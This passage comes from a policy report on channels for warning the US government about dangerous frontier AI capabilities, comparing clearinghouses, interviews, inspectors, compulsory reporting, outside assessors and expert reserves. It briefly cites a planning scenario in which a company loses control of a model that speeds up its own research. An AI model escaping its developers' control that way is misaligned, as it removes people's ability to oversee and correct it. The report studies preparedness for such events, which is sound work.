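A clearinghouse would probably help most with biology, where no agency is currently required to act on a worrying test result. In a second imagined case, academic researchers find that a new design tool can produce workable viruses that today's DNA screening would miss. The biology group confirms the finding in a military laboratory and works with DNA suppliers on better screening. The group has six to 12 months before many others could build a similar tool.

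The weakest part of the plan is its first step, recognizing a dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues assume that testers can do this, but METR's experience in 2026 shows how uncertain the best testers still are. Many of the experts O'Brien's team interviewed also thought that existing definitions were too vague. A company that doesn't know what counts as dangerous may report almost everything to protect itself, or almost nothing.

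Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury, the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by July 2, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes its job as coordinating the finding, checking and repair of software flaws. The clearinghouse would handle a flaw that Mythos found, but not a report that a model like Mythos exists.

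### Interviews and inspectors

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) worked through three imagined emergencies to see where the US government would fail. In the first, a company loses control of a model that is speeding up its own research. In the second, a foreign power steals a model's weights, and in the third, people use an openly released model to make a biological weapon.

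They found gaps at every stage. The federal reporting rule then in force covered the results of formal safety tests, so a company whose researchers noticed something alarming in ordinary work might not have had to report it. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why a model that is good at AI research matters to national security.

Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers. They also wanted a hotline whose staff understand AI, and a preparedness office to write plans and run drills. Their boldest proposal was to station government auditors inside the companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

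Interviews are the cheapest of these, and they can reveal suspicions that no reporting form covers. Researchers would need legal protection to speak freely, since many have signed confidentiality agreements. Regular official interviews would be more reliable than a DARPA manager's phone calls to a former student, because they would continue after the manager left.

Inspectors would have the best view of models that companies use but never release. They would need companies' consent or a new law to get access, and O'Brien and colleagues note that NIST might be the wrong agency to employ them because it isn't a regulator. The comparison with nuclear power is also limited because reactors change slowly and their inspectors know what safe operation looks like. Frontier models change every few months, and experts have not agreed on which test results should cause alarm, so an inspector could observe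 a dangerous model without recognizing the danger.

### Reports on models used only inside companies

In the runaway-research case, the company's new model makes AI research ten times faster. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a smaller speedup has already begun.

*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the law require companies to report their models' capabilities, their incidents and their stocks of computing hardware, with particular attention to AI that can automate AI research. Officials would need the warning before such a system existed. If companies didn't have to report, one could train a catastrophically dangerous model "without government officials even knowing it existed".

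The 2023 reporting rule came closest to this. Even before President Trump revoked it, O'Brien and colleagues doubted that it would last. It rested on a section of the Defense Production Act that officials had mostly used for limited surveys of defense suppliers. The Commerce Department bureau that received the reports was not ready to share them widely with other agencies, so even if a company had fully complied, its warning might not have reached anyone able to act.

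Requiring companies to report alarming results within days would be faster than California's quarterly summaries of internal risk, but it would again depend on a clear definition of "alarming." Companies would also object that every report puts trade secrets at risk, which is a reason to leave design and training methods out of the reports.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security, suggests that companies keep sharing information voluntarily. Meanwhile, the White House science office and CAISI would prepare a plan for compulsory reports and tests in case voluntary sharing proved inadequate. The report also proposes a law to protect whistleblowers, contingency plans for particular emergencies, and regular exercises with companies.

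The plan's main attraction is that an administration that dislikes regulation could accept it. Officials would have difficulty knowing when to use it, because they can't easily tell that voluntary sharing has failed if they don't know what companies have left out. They would need to choose a trigger in advance, such as a developer refusing a test or officials learning of a serious capability from the press.

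### Getting outside experts in time

The channel also needs people who can respond to its warnings. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, found in its 2025 report *Building AI Surge Capacity* that most people with the skills to handle an AI emergency work outside government. Even fast-track federal hiring routinely takes three to six months. A top-secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year, and the many AI experts who aren't US citizens generally can't get one. Models' time horizons would double or triple while an agency waited for one fast-track hire.

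LawAI proposes a reserve corps of experts whom the government would clear in advance, train together and call up in a crisis. Salvador and colleagues want a similar reserve whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs. They suggest that Congress give the Pentagon $100 million to try it. Many of the best reservists would have a conflict of interest, because they would work for AI companies and own shares in them. They could help repair damage after an attack, but they should not decide whether a competitor's model is dangerous.

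Outside experts could also check the NSA's decisions about covered frontier models. Under Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a company can refuse to hand over its model but can't opt out of the label. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the label comes from a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

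The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money because their outside work is limited. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, an organization that gets a model early.

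An extra assessor would take up part of a review that lasts at most 30 days. The centers are also independent of the developers but not of the Pentagon, which buys a lot of AI. Still, an assessor who caught one serious mistake in the NSA's benchmark would probably be worth the delay.

The table judges each proposal by the four things that early warning requires.

| Proposal | Who sees the capability? | Do they understand it? | Does the news reach someone able to act? | Is there time left? | Tried by December 2026? |
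|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous measurement | Officials, once a model is on sale | Yes, for the dangers they test | Only with close links to policymakers | Months for open models, little for frontier ones | Partly, by CAISI |
| Horizon-scanning office | Analysts, who see trends more than single models | In general terms | Depends on the office's standing | Years, if the trend is smooth | Not as proposed |
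| Capability clearinghouse | Anyone who tests a model | Yes, with expert working groups | Yes, by design | Weeks or months | No; the 2026 clearinghouse handles software flaws |
| Interviews and inspectors | Officials, including models in internal use | Partly | Only if an office is ready to receive it | Probably the most of any proposal | No |
| Compulsory reports on internal models | The company, which then tells officials | Partly | Depends on who receives the report | Depends on the deadline | Federally until January 2025; now in California |
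| Outside assessors | No one new | Better than the NSA alone | No change | Slightly less | No |
| Reserve corps | No one new | Yes | No change | More, because the response is faster | No |

### Customer, tester and enforcer

An agency that receives a warning may also want to use the model or have the power to punish the company that made it. Either can discourage companies from sharing information with the agency.

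National security agencies are under orders to buy more from AI companies. Trump's June 2026 memorandum calls for deeper partnerships with the companies, DiMolfetta reported. An agency that is also a customer may want to keep a model's new hacking skill secret so it can use it, and a company hoping for a contract has a reason to play down its model's faults.

A customer can also influence what its suppliers tell others. An executive order of November 20, 2026 said that agencies should consider ending the contracts of companies that fail to tell the White House about requests from Congress or to follow its instructions on what to withhold, and barring those companies from future contracts (Will, 2026, *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*). A frontier developer that sells to the government could therefore lose business by frankly answering a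 congressional committee's question about a dangerous model. Congress would need such answers to decide whether to require reporting by law.

The risk of punishment is just as real. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from its contractors, and the Commerce Department's order led the company to withdraw its newest models within hours. A developer that finds a hole in its own safeguards now has reason to fear that reporting it might bring similar punishment.

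So far, though, companies have kept talking, as Anthropic did about Mythos and three companies did about encryption. They had reasons to share these discoveries, since they needed other people to fix software and replace encryption. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed the company and that outsiders could not make themselves.

There is a strong case for telling security agencies anyway. The NSA could judge the encryption discoveries, keep them secret and press the owners of sensitive networks to act. Few civilian offices could have done any of this. Security agencies also hold classified information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so they may recognize a danger that a company's testers would miss.

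That is a good reason for security agencies to check a warning and respond to it, but someone else could receive it first. O'Brien and colleagues propose a coordinator that collects reports and passes them on, and they say it should not depend heavily on any one party. They thought NIST was a promising choice because companies would worry less about reporting to an agency that doesn't regulate them.

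That argument has been weaker since June 2026, because NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which acted against Anthropic's models. A company can't be sure that a report to one Commerce office won't reach another, so legal limits on how the report is used matter more than which office receives it.

O'Brien and colleagues describe agreements in which an agency promises to use a report only for stated purposes. The agreements would protect companies from liability for what they report and penalize them for failing to report. They would also need to remove a legal risk of testing. A company whose model works out nuclear secrets could face criminal penalties for possessing them, even if it discovered this while testing for that danger.

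| | Civilian tester, such as CAISI | Independent body, such as a federally funded research center | Security agency, such as the NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main strength | Tests models for several kinds of danger | Has no wish to use the model itself | Knows hacking, codes and classified threats |
| Secrecy | CAISI does unclassified work | Some have secure buildings and cleared staff | Strong |
| Why a company might hold back | Its parent department can punish the company | Fear of leaks, and doubts about who pays it | The agency may use, classify or restrict the discovery |
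| Power to act | Almost none | None | Can direct the owners of sensitive networks, but can't delay a release |

A civilian coordinator with cleared staff looks like the best first recipient for reports, as long as it is required to pass urgent ones to the right security agency the same day. An independent body would be most useful for settling disputes. In June the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a flaw in Fable 5 was, and no neutral expert had the standing to decide.

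### A test for any proposed channel

Officials and critics can ask the questions below about any proposed channel. A channel can give early warning only if the answer to each of the first five is yes. A no to any of the others suggests that the channel will miss some warnings or stop working after a few years.

| Question | A case where the answer was no |
|---|---|
| Can officials learn about a model before its release, even if the company never means to sell it? | DIU learns mainly about products on offer |
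| Does alarming news arrive within days? | California's summaries of internal risk arrive about every three months |
| Can the people who receive the news test the model themselves? | CISA had no access to Mythos two weeks after its announcement |
| Does a named agency have both the job and the power to act on this kind of danger? | No one coordinated defenses against small drones until 2019 |
| Will the remedy be ready before others have the same capability? | Jammers and other defenses were scarce when drones attacked troops in Mosul |
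| Can a company report bad news without punishment, and does it face a penalty for hiding it? | The review under Executive Order 14409 has no penalty for staying silent |
| If the recipient wants to use the model, does someone else get the same news? | The NSA knew of a powerful attack on codes and asked IBM to keep quiet |
| Can an employee or outside tester report a danger without the company's permission? | DARPA managers' friends at AI companies have usually signed confidentiality agreements |
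| Would officials notice if a company stopped reporting? | DIU can't tell which firms chose not to apply |
| Does anyone count the warnings, including the false alarms? | DIU counted proposals, but not what its staff learned from them |
| Would the channel survive a new president or a quarrel with one company? | President Trump revoked the 2023 reporting rule on his first day back in office |
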